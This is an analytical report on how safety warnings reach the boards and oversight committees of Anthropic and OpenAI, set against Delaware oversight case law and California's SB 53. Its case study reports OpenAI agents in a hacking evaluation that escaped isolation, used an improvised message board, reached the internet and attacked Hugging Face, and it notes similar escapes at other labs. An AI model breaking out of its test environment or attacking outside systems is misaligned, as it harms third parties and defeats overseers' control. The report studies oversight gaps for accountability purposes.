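According to one employee, Anthropic's trustees used to receive two kinds of report before the company went ahead with a release. Capability Reports covered what a model could do, and Safeguards Reports covered the protections around it. The company introduced both in October 2024. The employee described the practice while defending the trust in an online discussion. In the imaginary calendar, the trustees would have had the reports on M before 1 June.

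This account is brief and comes from someone with an interest in the company's reputation. It describes trustees receiving the reports, not approving them. Even without a veto, a trustee who sees a worrying result a week before a release can ask the directors elected by the trust to delay it.

The earlier policy also gave overseers a simpler standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks at an acceptable level. A director could ask whether those measures were in place. Under the current policy, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and a director finds it much harder to show that this judgement is wrong.

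Still, the newer policy has advantages for the trustees. Besides the regular briefings, they get a Risk Report on how several models and their safeguards affect the overall danger, which separate reports on individual models might not show. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by keeping the periodic report and sending directors a shorter assessment before each release.

Version 3.4 still appears to have been the latest in November 2026. More changes may follow. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus discusses possible policy updates to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

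### OpenAI's briefings before a release

OpenAI ties its main safety briefings to releases. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that under the framework the advisory group also determines which threats to consider and whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Two groups of managers may therefore have agreed on an answer before the SSC hears about a model.

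OpenAI promised in 2024 that, besides briefings on major releases, the committee and the full board would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, as well as reports on monitoring after release. The committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, so its members might hear about a disagreement that the leadership left out of its briefing.

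OpenAI did not define a "major" release in these promises, so an update that gave an existing model access to new tools might not qualify even if it made the model more dangerous. OpenAI also did not promise to send the SSC the advisory group's recommendation, which the SSC would particularly need to see if the leadership had rejected it.

Some evidence suggests that the SSC receives information early enough to affect releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had led to delays. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and reports him as saying that nobody at the company resisted. The group also notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers, so it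 is hard to tell whether the committee stopped anything dangerous or mostly waited for missing documents.

The SSC can act on a briefing it receives before a release because it can halt the release. That power gives force to its requests for more data, even if nobody mentions it. Reports on monitoring after release are less useful in this respect, since the published terms don't make clear that the committee can withdraw a model.

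OpenAI has since described reviews at earlier stages too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the imaginary calendar, M would have one review before staff started using it in April and another before its release in June. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The committee can therefore look at internal deployment, but OpenAI doesn't promise that anyone will tell it beforehand.

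### A second framework, and a revision still to come

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The group says that it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company, leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and makes outside testing optional.

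OpenAI could face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so it has a reason to promise less there. The Preparedness Framework also remained in effect. For the SSC, the difference between the two frameworks matters most before a release. If staff were already using M internally, that use would be covered by the Preparedness Framework but largely not by the newer one.

The older document also predates the restructuring of October 2025, so it doesn't reflect the SSC's current position or powers. It has no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of capability, its highest. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level but, as Not For Private Gain points out, it rated its Astra model critical for cyber capabilities without having updated the framework. SSC members could ask whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, but they had no published standard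 to compare them with.

There is also a dispute about who prepares the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report was right, the SSC would need to find out who now does the work behind its briefings and whether they have the same freedom to report bad news.

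OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The decision came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and as Astra neared the critical level. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by 18 November. Its post of that date describes new requirements, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), but not a new procedure for reporting to the board. It is therefore still unclear how long before a release the SSC will receive its papers, or whether it will have to be told when the leadership rejects the advisory group's advice.

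## How does news of an incident travel from staff to directors?

Anthropic promises its board a quarterly update on staff reports that the company may have broken its own safety policy, and faster notice of serious reports it has confirmed. OpenAI has published deadlines for alerting its engineers, but none for telling its directors. In 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed warning signs about six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public record doesn't appear to show when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about these signs.

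### How escalation works

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority to deal with it. At a software company, it usually starts with an automatic alert or an employee who notices something odd. An on-call engineer investigates the problem and grades its severity. Under the company's incident plan, the grade determines who must be told and how soon. A problem with the lowest grade might need only a note that the team can read later. For one with the highest grade, staff might have to call the head of security immediately, at any hour, and the general counsel might have to call the board's chair within a day.

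The first grade an engineer gives an incident therefore largely determines whether directors hear about it, and the engineer may have to choose it in the middle of the night with only an hour's evidence. Grading a false alarm too high wakes several executives, stops expensive work and is quickly noticed, whereas an engineer who grades a real problem too low may never find out. A plan can counter this pressure to grade low by telling people to escalate when in doubt, but that produces more false alarms, and directors who got one every week would soon stop reading them closely.

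AI incidents are especially hard to grade because they fall between specialisms. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August 2026, acknowledges that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such an incident may take people from several teams. Suppose an alert shows a program searching an internal network, and a security engineer traces it to one of the company's own tests. The engineer may be relieved that there is no intruder, while an alignment researcher could be alarmed that the model searched the network without being asked to.

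### Anthropic's route for noncompliance reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how a noncompliance report should travel.

1. A member of staff submits a report, either named or anonymous. The policy doesn't specify whether an informal talk with a manager counts as one.
2. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to another recipient. Staff must have a choice, which includes at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.
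3. The company investigates promptly, corrects the problem if the report proves to be right, and records both the report and the findings.
4. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that the investigators could not substantiate.
5. If the company determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it notifies the board promptly. It may also tell the public.

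The quarterly update is useful because it includes the reports that managers rejected. If four people complain about the same test in one quarter and investigators dismiss all four complaints, a director can ask why. But Anthropic does not specify how much detail the update must contain. An update that said only "Seven reports, none substantiated" might meet the requirement while giving a director almost nothing to question.

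Directors get prompt notice of a report only after Anthropic has confirmed it and judged the risk to be material. If an investigation takes ten weeks, they may first learn of the allegation from a routine update. They would never get prompt notice of a serious allegation that nobody could prove because the relevant logs were gone. Anthropic could instead notify directors of any credible report that would be serious if true. Directors would then hear sooner, but they would also hear about more reports that turn out to be wrong.

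The RSO is also in an awkward position. The RSO carries out the policy, so a report that the company has broken it will often be partly about the RSO's work, even if it accuses nobody of misconduct. It isn't obvious whether such a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. A worried employee can avoid this problem by reporting to the other executive.

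An Anthropic employee has described the system in an online discussion. Staff file reports through an outside company's website, which they can reach from a personal computer or after leaving Anthropic. They get a password that lets them return and answer questions while staying anonymous. Reports go to the RSO by default, but staff can send them to the board instead. When the employee wrote, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, handled reports to the board.

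Since she is a director, that arrangement would satisfy the policy, which doesn't require the director to be independent. But it would do little to reassure someone who thought the RSO had given way to pressure from top executives. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement since. The policy also promises these updates only to the board, so trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) depend on directors or managers to pass them on.

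The most important limit of this route is that it covers noncompliance, which an incident may not involve. If Anthropic published a Risk Report a week late, that would be noncompliance even though it endangered nobody. A model could also break into another company's computers without anyone at Anthropic breaching the policy. Directors would then hear about it through this route only if an employee suspected a breach and submitted a report. The employee mentioned other, fairly standard ways to raise other concerns, but the policy sets no deadline for telling the board about an incident.

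### Who at OpenAI knew what before the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test were supposed to work in isolation, but some reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contain enough dates to reconstruct much of what the company's staff knew.

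| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
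| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service | Responders, who found that the service was compromised and opened a security incident; the leaders responsible for incident response |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw in the service | JFrog, the supplier |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations | Unclear |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
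| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | OpenAI staff, who did not yet know the cause |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | Responders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The public |

The responders on 27 June had found the message board and knew which test the agents came from. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or say whether anyone senior checked that advice. The staff may have thought they had solved the mystery once they had traced the activity to an OpenAI test.

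On 5 July the problem reached people with more authority. Two groups of employees had separately seen the agents' message board by then, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the meaning of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The leaders dealt with a damaged software service and the flaws they could find in it, and the evaluations restarted two days later. If they had known what happened in late May, they would have had good reason to ask what the agents had been trying to do.

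Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the open internet. That is a fair description of the company, since one of its teams knew. But if a director had asked the head of incident response in early July whether any model had escaped its test environment, the head could honestly have said no. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On-call staff saw the signs in June but let the run continue, and the company's leaders missed them in July.

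OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter post, it writes "should" instead of "could" and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

Nearly all the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI asked the outside researchers who investigated its agents' behaviour to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's account is fairly unflattering, which makes it more believable, but it names teams rather than individuals and leaves out who approved the restart.

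### When did the SSC hear?

No published source appears to show when anyone first told the SSC about these events. The earliest firmly dated evidence of its involvement is from 24 July, when Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's public notice (2026), dated 21 July, contains a similar sentence, but the company later added to the notice, so the sentence may be newer.

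Soon after the disclosure, the security company DoControl wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. This account is second-hand, but it fits the statement of 24 July. The committee therefore knew of the attack within four days of when OpenAI discovered its own part in it, and perhaps on the same day.

Whether the SSC knew about the earlier signs matters more for judging how well escalation worked. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the previous failures to contain the models. It asked OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed as it discovered each incident, and what the committee had done in response.

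The technical report mentions that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response, but describes the SSC's role only in general terms. This doesn't mean that executives kept the news from the committee. But the report gives the times of many events to the minute, such as the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI could, without helping an attacker, add the time at which someone phoned the SSC's chair.

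If the SSC had heard about the outage on 6 July, it might not have been able to forbid the restart, because the published agreement with California mentions halting releases and this was an internal test. It could still have asked managers whether they knew what the agents were saying to each other and whether anyone had seen this before. To answer, managers would have had to look beyond the security team, and they might have found the people who had seen the message board in May. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee consists of part-time directors and that there is no public evidence of dedicated support staff, so it may not have been ready to pursue an answer within a day.

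### Would a quarterly update have arrived in time?

Anthropic's quarterly schedule is useful to test against these dates, though it does not bind OpenAI. Suppose a board receives a safety update every 91 days, and staff notice a warning on 26 May. If that date could fall anywhere in the cycle with equal probability, the next update is equally likely to come on any of the 91 days starting with 26 May. The attack began on 11 July, and 46 of those days fall before it. The chance that no scheduled update arrives before the attack begins is therefore 45 in 91, or about 49%.

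The same method gives the chance that other warnings, or boards with other schedules, would miss an update before the attack.

| Time between updates | Warning on 26 May | Warning on 27 June | Warning on 5 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 days | 49% | 85% | 93% |
| 30 days | 0% | 53% | 80% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 14% |

These figures are for the best case, in which a warning goes into an update even if both fall on the same day. If managers finish the quarterly paper a week before directors receive it, the chance that the May warning misses them rises to 52 in 91, or 57%.

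More frequent updates would help only if the people writing them knew about the warning. The OpenAI leaders dealing with the July outage did not, so a weekly update from them would have left it out. A better rule would be triggered by something a junior engineer can observe. For example, whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, the company could tell the SSC's chair within a day. The team that noticed this in late May could then have reported it without first working out what it meant.

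Under Anthropic's conditions for prompt notice, by contrast, someone must first confirm a report and judge its importance. That is reasonable for a complaint about a colleague's conduct, because the complaint might be malicious. It suits a fast-moving technical failure less well, because staff can often see what a model did long before they understand why.

### The employees who wrote to executives

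The New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security measures. The newspaper had seen the messages but did not name the employees.

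OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took such concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety issues, had slowed some AI development, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The emails seem to have been about monitoring in general, so they aren't evidence that executives knew about the message board. They were still highly relevant, because OpenAI later admitted that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

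The warning reached top executives, but it may have gone no further. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. Not For Private Gain describes Altman as the only member of management on OpenAI's board. If both accounts are right, the people who usually decided security questions were not directors. A warning could reach everyone who normally handled security without any board member seeing it, unless someone chose to forward it.

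Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wrote on the day of the Times report that OpenAI should replace its management and that he assumed the board would do nothing. The Times report does not show whether directors had seen the emails, which makes the board's conduct hard to judge. Pusateri's reply doesn't settle the question, because he did not say whether any of the internal channels leads to a director.

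Employees must also believe that a channel is safe to use. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers the dismissal of three people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They published a letter answering allegations about why they had lost their jobs, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Staff who watched the dispute might hesitate before taking the next warning over a manager's head, even though the dismissals do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns. Directors who rely on staff to come forward should want to know whether they do.

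### OpenAI's new deadlines

OpenAI has changed its procedures since the attack. Its automated monitors now alert security and research staff to worrying behaviour, with a target of 30 minutes from detection. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The second half of this rule would have mattered more on 27 June. The staff on call that day had an alert and had correctly identified its source, so speed was not the problem. They decided to let the run continue. If someone had graded the alert as severe under the new rule, the staff would have been expected to stop the run, because the alarm was real.

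OpenAI is also adding a plan for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The new plan will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve restarting one. This would fill the gap in escalation between the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI says the plan includes notifying affected outside parties where appropriate, but mentions no deadline for notifying the SSC.

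On 16 September, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing safety incidents to the public. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice in the meantime. Legal or security obligations can delay the details.

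Applying these limits to the earlier signals would have made a large difference in May and a smaller one in June. If the time limits had run from 26 May, OpenAI would have had to publish by 3 June on the faster track or 11 June on the slower one, a month or more before the attack. If they had run from Saturday 27 June, the deadlines would have been 7 July or 15 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday, and the later date is two days after the attack ended. The deadlines might have been later, since Fried and Sabin don't specify whether the limits run from the employee's report or from the reviewers' decision.

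Their account of the process does not mention the board. If reviewers disagree with employees who want OpenAI to disclose an incident, the employees can appeal to senior leadership. The two employees in the Times report had already written to top executives, so an appeal might have brought them the same answer. Directors can read whatever OpenAI publishes, but an SSC member could then learn of an incident at the same time as a journalist, or not learn of it if managers decided against publishing. OpenAI could prevent this by sending the committee every flagged case, with the reviewers' decision, before the public deadline.

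The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with the new process show how long news could take before the process existed. The earliest dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure. It is unclear how much of the delay came before staff noticed the incidents and how much came after, when someone could have told the board.

### The Medicare portal and other companies' incidents

That distinction also matters in the case of a portal belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The access took place in June 2026, was discovered in August, and was reported to the government in September. Discovery therefore took between 32 and 91 days, depending on the exact dates. No rule about informing directors could have helped during that time, because nobody yet had anything to report. Between one and 60 more days passed before the government was told. Managers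 could have told directors at any point in that second period, but the dates do not show whether they did.

Hugging Face noticed the hack first, and OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to a Reuters report that Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'* summarises. An outside company can be the first to report an incident, and its message may arrive at a customer support desk or a general security address. An incident plan needs to cover those messages too, or whether the board hears about the incident could depend on who happens to read them.

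Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other computer systems in 2026, the Times reported. Anthropic published an account of three such incidents on 30 July. The press reports focus on what the models did and whom they affected. They don't cover what the three companies told their boards, though the companies may still have informed them.

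For Anthropic, at least, the published policy gives some idea of when directors would be told about an incident. Version 3.4 had been in force for three weeks when the company disclosed its incidents. If an employee had reported them as possible breaches of the policy, the company would have had to tell the board in the next quarterly update, or sooner if it confirmed a breach and thought the safety risk material. If everyone regarded them as mistakes in setting up a test, the noncompliance procedure would not have required anyone to tell the board.

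## What does the law require directors to be told and to do?

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the most serious risks their company faces, and not to ignore the warnings they receive. Directors can decide when and in what form they receive reports. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to share anonymous safety disclosures from staff with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Most other AI safety rules require companies to report to a government office rather than the board.

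### The duty of oversight

The duty goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies are run. The court wrote that directors should judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring them appropriate information in time. Directors decide how much detail they need, and the court did not expect them to know everything that happens in a large company.

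Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then "consciously failed" to monitor it, as quoted in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*.

*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines after employees failed to comply with the federal Bank Secrecy Act. Its directors had approved policies, made particular departments responsible for reporting suspicious activity, and received periodic reports. The claim against them failed because they had made a real effort to create a reporting system, even though it did not work.

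For either kind of breach, a court must find that the directors knew they were not doing their job, according to Compliance Week's summary of *Stone*. Neither carelessness nor a terrible outcome is enough. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court judgment, lists several claims that courts dismissed despite serious harm. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and customers of General Motors died, but both companies had systems for reporting risk to directors. A court also dismissed a claim over backdated stock options, even though managers had intentionally hidden the backdating from the audit committee.

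By the same reasoning, if the head of safety in the earlier hypothetical had deliberately removed the six runs from the board paper, directors who had a reasonable system and no sign of trouble would probably not be liable. The duty therefore does little to offset the protection directors have when they rely in good faith on managers' reports.

Procedural rules also make it harder for stockholders to sue directors over a breach. A stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Because directors normally decide whether their company should sue, the stockholder must first show that too many of them could not make that decision impartially. The stockholder must also allege specific facts before getting the chance to question witnesses.

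Those facts often come from minutes and board papers, which stockholders can ask to inspect. Minutes that record no discussion of safety can be a stockholder's best evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can produce.

### What Blue Bell's directors did not hear

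Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made almost only ice cream, recalled all its products in 2015 because of contamination with the bacterium listeria. Eight adults fell ill and three of them died. A stockholder sued and used the company's records to compare what managers knew with what the board heard. The court had to assume his account was true when it decided whether the case could continue.

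| Date | What managers knew | What the minutes show the board heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Five tests were positive for listeria | Nothing about listeria |
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant on the 20th and 24th | Nothing about listeria on 29 January, or in February or March |
| April 2014 | More listeria results came in, and three tests found coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a "good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
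| September 2014 | Listeria tests kept coming back positive, with ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13–21 February 2015 | Texas health officials and the company's own staff found listeria | Nothing about listeria on 19 February |
| 23–25 February 2015 | The company began a limited recall | News of the recall on 25 February |

The board therefore first heard of the problem 13 months after the laboratory's report of 20 January 2014. Regulators had also been finding faults at the plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, and had reported some of them directly to Paul Kruse, the chief executive.

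Even after the recall began, the directors left the response to managers instead of calling frequent emergency meetings. On 25 March, two days after a further recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive, management and employees.

The board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to give the board safety reports. Managers shared good news with the board when they chose to, and in Strine's account this news gave a very different picture from the reports they kept to themselves.

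A lower court had dismissed the claim as a complaint that an existing system had worked badly, since Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, hired an outside laboratory and gave the board regular reports on operations. The Supreme Court disagreed because the sanitation arrangements informed managers and regulators but did not ensure that safety information reached the directors. Reports on "operational issues" were not enough either, because managers at any company discuss operations with the board, and the duty would be meaningless if that satisfied it.

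The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that depended on a single product. A board that made no effort to stay informed about such an issue might have acted in bad faith, so the claim could proceed. The stockholder gained the right to gather more evidence, but the court did not find that the directors had broken the law.

The Supreme Court also considered directors' personal loyalties. To sue the two executives involved, the stockholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had counted only seven. The eighth vote belonged to W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family, which had also helped get a college building named after him. Rankin had once voted against Paul Kruse over whether to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, but the Supreme Court thought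 suing Kruse would be much harder for him and counted him as potentially biased.

The same reasoning could affect a suit against Dario Amodei, since his sister sits on Anthropic's board. But she is one of six current directors, so a stockholder would still need to cast doubt on several others.

### Boeing before and between the crashes

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The 2021 judgment in *In re Boeing* allowed stockholders to pursue claims against the directors over two periods. According to The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the board allegedly failed to set up ways to oversee safety before the first crash, then ignored safety warnings before the second.

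The allegations about the first period closely resembled those against Blue Bell's board. Managers knew that one faulty sensor could cause a new flight-control program to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had engineers and managers working on safety, but its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. Managers did not have to report regularly to the board on aircraft safety, and employees had no established way to get safety complaints to the board. When managers discussed the 737 MAX with the board, they mostly talked about production and sales.

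After the first crash, the directors could no longer plausibly claim to know of no problem. Yet the board held its first call about the crash on 23 November 2018, 25 days later, and attendance was optional. Managers assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 the board decided to postpone an internal investigation while regulators did theirs, and the second crash happened the next month.

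Blue Bell's directors might have learned more if they had required managers to send them the test results. Boeing's directors had a public warning and, according to the stockholders, accepted management's explanation without testing it. The judge thought these facts could support a claim that the directors had consciously ignored a red flag. As in the Blue Bell case, the question was whether the claim could continue, not whether it was true.

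*Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the decision in a series of cases in which independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee core product risks. The Boeing case settled before trial, and the court approved the settlement in March 2022. Under its terms, Boeing received $237.5 million, created an independent safety committee, separated the roles of chair and chief executive, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

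### Why Boeing's directors won the second case

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Stockholders sued again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026. The same judge had written the 2021 judgment, which reached a different result on different facts about the company.

By then Boeing's directors received a lot of safety information. Their safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Incident reports were meant to reach the board or the committee within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that. Other reports covered supplier defects, debris left inside aircraft and repairs to earlier mistakes.

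Some of this information was worrying. In June 2023, for example, managers told the safety committee that repairs to earlier mistakes had risen by 2.4% since 2022. The directors also knew that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and that a major supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, was sending it defective parts. But managers also reported what they were doing about these problems, and in October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit.

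Zurn found that nothing in the reports had put directors on notice of continuing violations of law, or of a risk of serious harm to the company that would have obliged them to act. Much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the blowout. She wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

This protection is sensible for people who oversee a complicated manufacturer, because directors might prefer to receive fewer reports if every report of a defect became a reason to sue them after an accident. But the case also shows that a board can satisfy the law without learning the most important fact. Boeing's directors had far more information than Blue Bell's, and a panel still came off a Boeing aircraft in flight.

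Boeing's safety committee learned from a December 2023 report that employees had submitted fewer safety concerns than in 2022. Boeing may have had fewer problems, or employees may have stopped believing that anyone would act on them. A director who wanted to know which was true would have had to ask, but directors rarely breach their duty of oversight by failing to ask a particular question.

### What these cases mean for an AI developer

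Model safety is probably "mission critical" for a company such as Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models much as Blue Bell depended on selling ice cream. How a court would treat a business like Alphabet, Google's parent, is less clear because it earns most of its money in other ways. The duty applies to Delaware corporations, but other states' law governs some developers, including Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington.

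*Marchand* suggests a fairly modest minimum. The board of an AI developer should make someone responsible for safety, discuss it regularly and require managers to bring important test results and incidents to directors. It should also keep minutes that show it did so. Anthropic and OpenAI both have board committees with safety responsibilities, and both have promised directors some regular information. A stockholder would therefore struggle to show that either board had made no effort.

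None of these judgments requires directors to see an assessment before every release, approve each release or hire their own experts. Directors can consider a serious risk and decide to accept it. If they do so in good faith and within the law, a court won't normally replace their judgement with its own.

A claim that directors ignored a warning could be more serious, but it would depend on what they had been told. If someone had told OpenAI's directors on 6 July about the agents' message board and their unauthorised access to the internet, and the directors had let the tests restart without asking questions, the case would resemble the allegations about Boeing between the two crashes. If nobody had told them, their position would be closer to that of the directors whose managers concealed the stock options. Directors thus face more legal risk if they receive a clear warning and do nothing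 than if they never receive one, so a vague board paper can suit both directors and managers.

Laws on AI safety may make it easier to bring claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight. That duty is strongest where directors knowingly let a company break the law. When a developer's safety framework was only a voluntary promise, breaching it might have been no more than a bad business decision. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so directors who learn of a serious breach and ignore it could be tolerating illegal conduct.

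No Delaware court appears to have applied the oversight duty to an AI developer's handling of model safety. Few people could bring such a case. Anthropic's stockholders have mostly been founders, employees and large investors, though a public share offering would add many more. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, so a state attorney general would be more likely than a stockholder to act against its members. Someone harmed by a model would need to bring a different kind of lawsuit, because any damages from an oversight claim go to the company.

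### What SB 53 sends to the board

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that will ensure the company carries it out, but the statute doesn't require a board committee or any approval by directors.

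The most direct provision about directors concerns whistleblowing. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

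The Act is in one respect stronger than Anthropic's own promise of a quarterly update. It requires the company to share the disclosures and responses themselves, which would let directors judge whether an investigator had dismissed a serious warning too quickly. A note that read "Seven reports, none substantiated" would probably not comply.

When an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person, but it must still share it with the other officers and directors. The wording does not clearly forbid the company to tell the accused person, and an accused chief executive could also hear about the complaint from an officer who received it. A board could close this gap by having an independent director receive such complaints first and decide who else needs to know.

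The process is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson with concerns might not qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who saw the OpenAI agents' message board in May might not have thought it pointed to harm on that scale.

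The Act does not guarantee that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) see these disclosures, because they are neither officers nor directors. Members of OpenAI's SSC who don't sit on the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC) may also lack this guarantee if the PBC is the developer under the Act. Either company could solve this by sending them the disclosures voluntarily.

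### Incidents that go to the state

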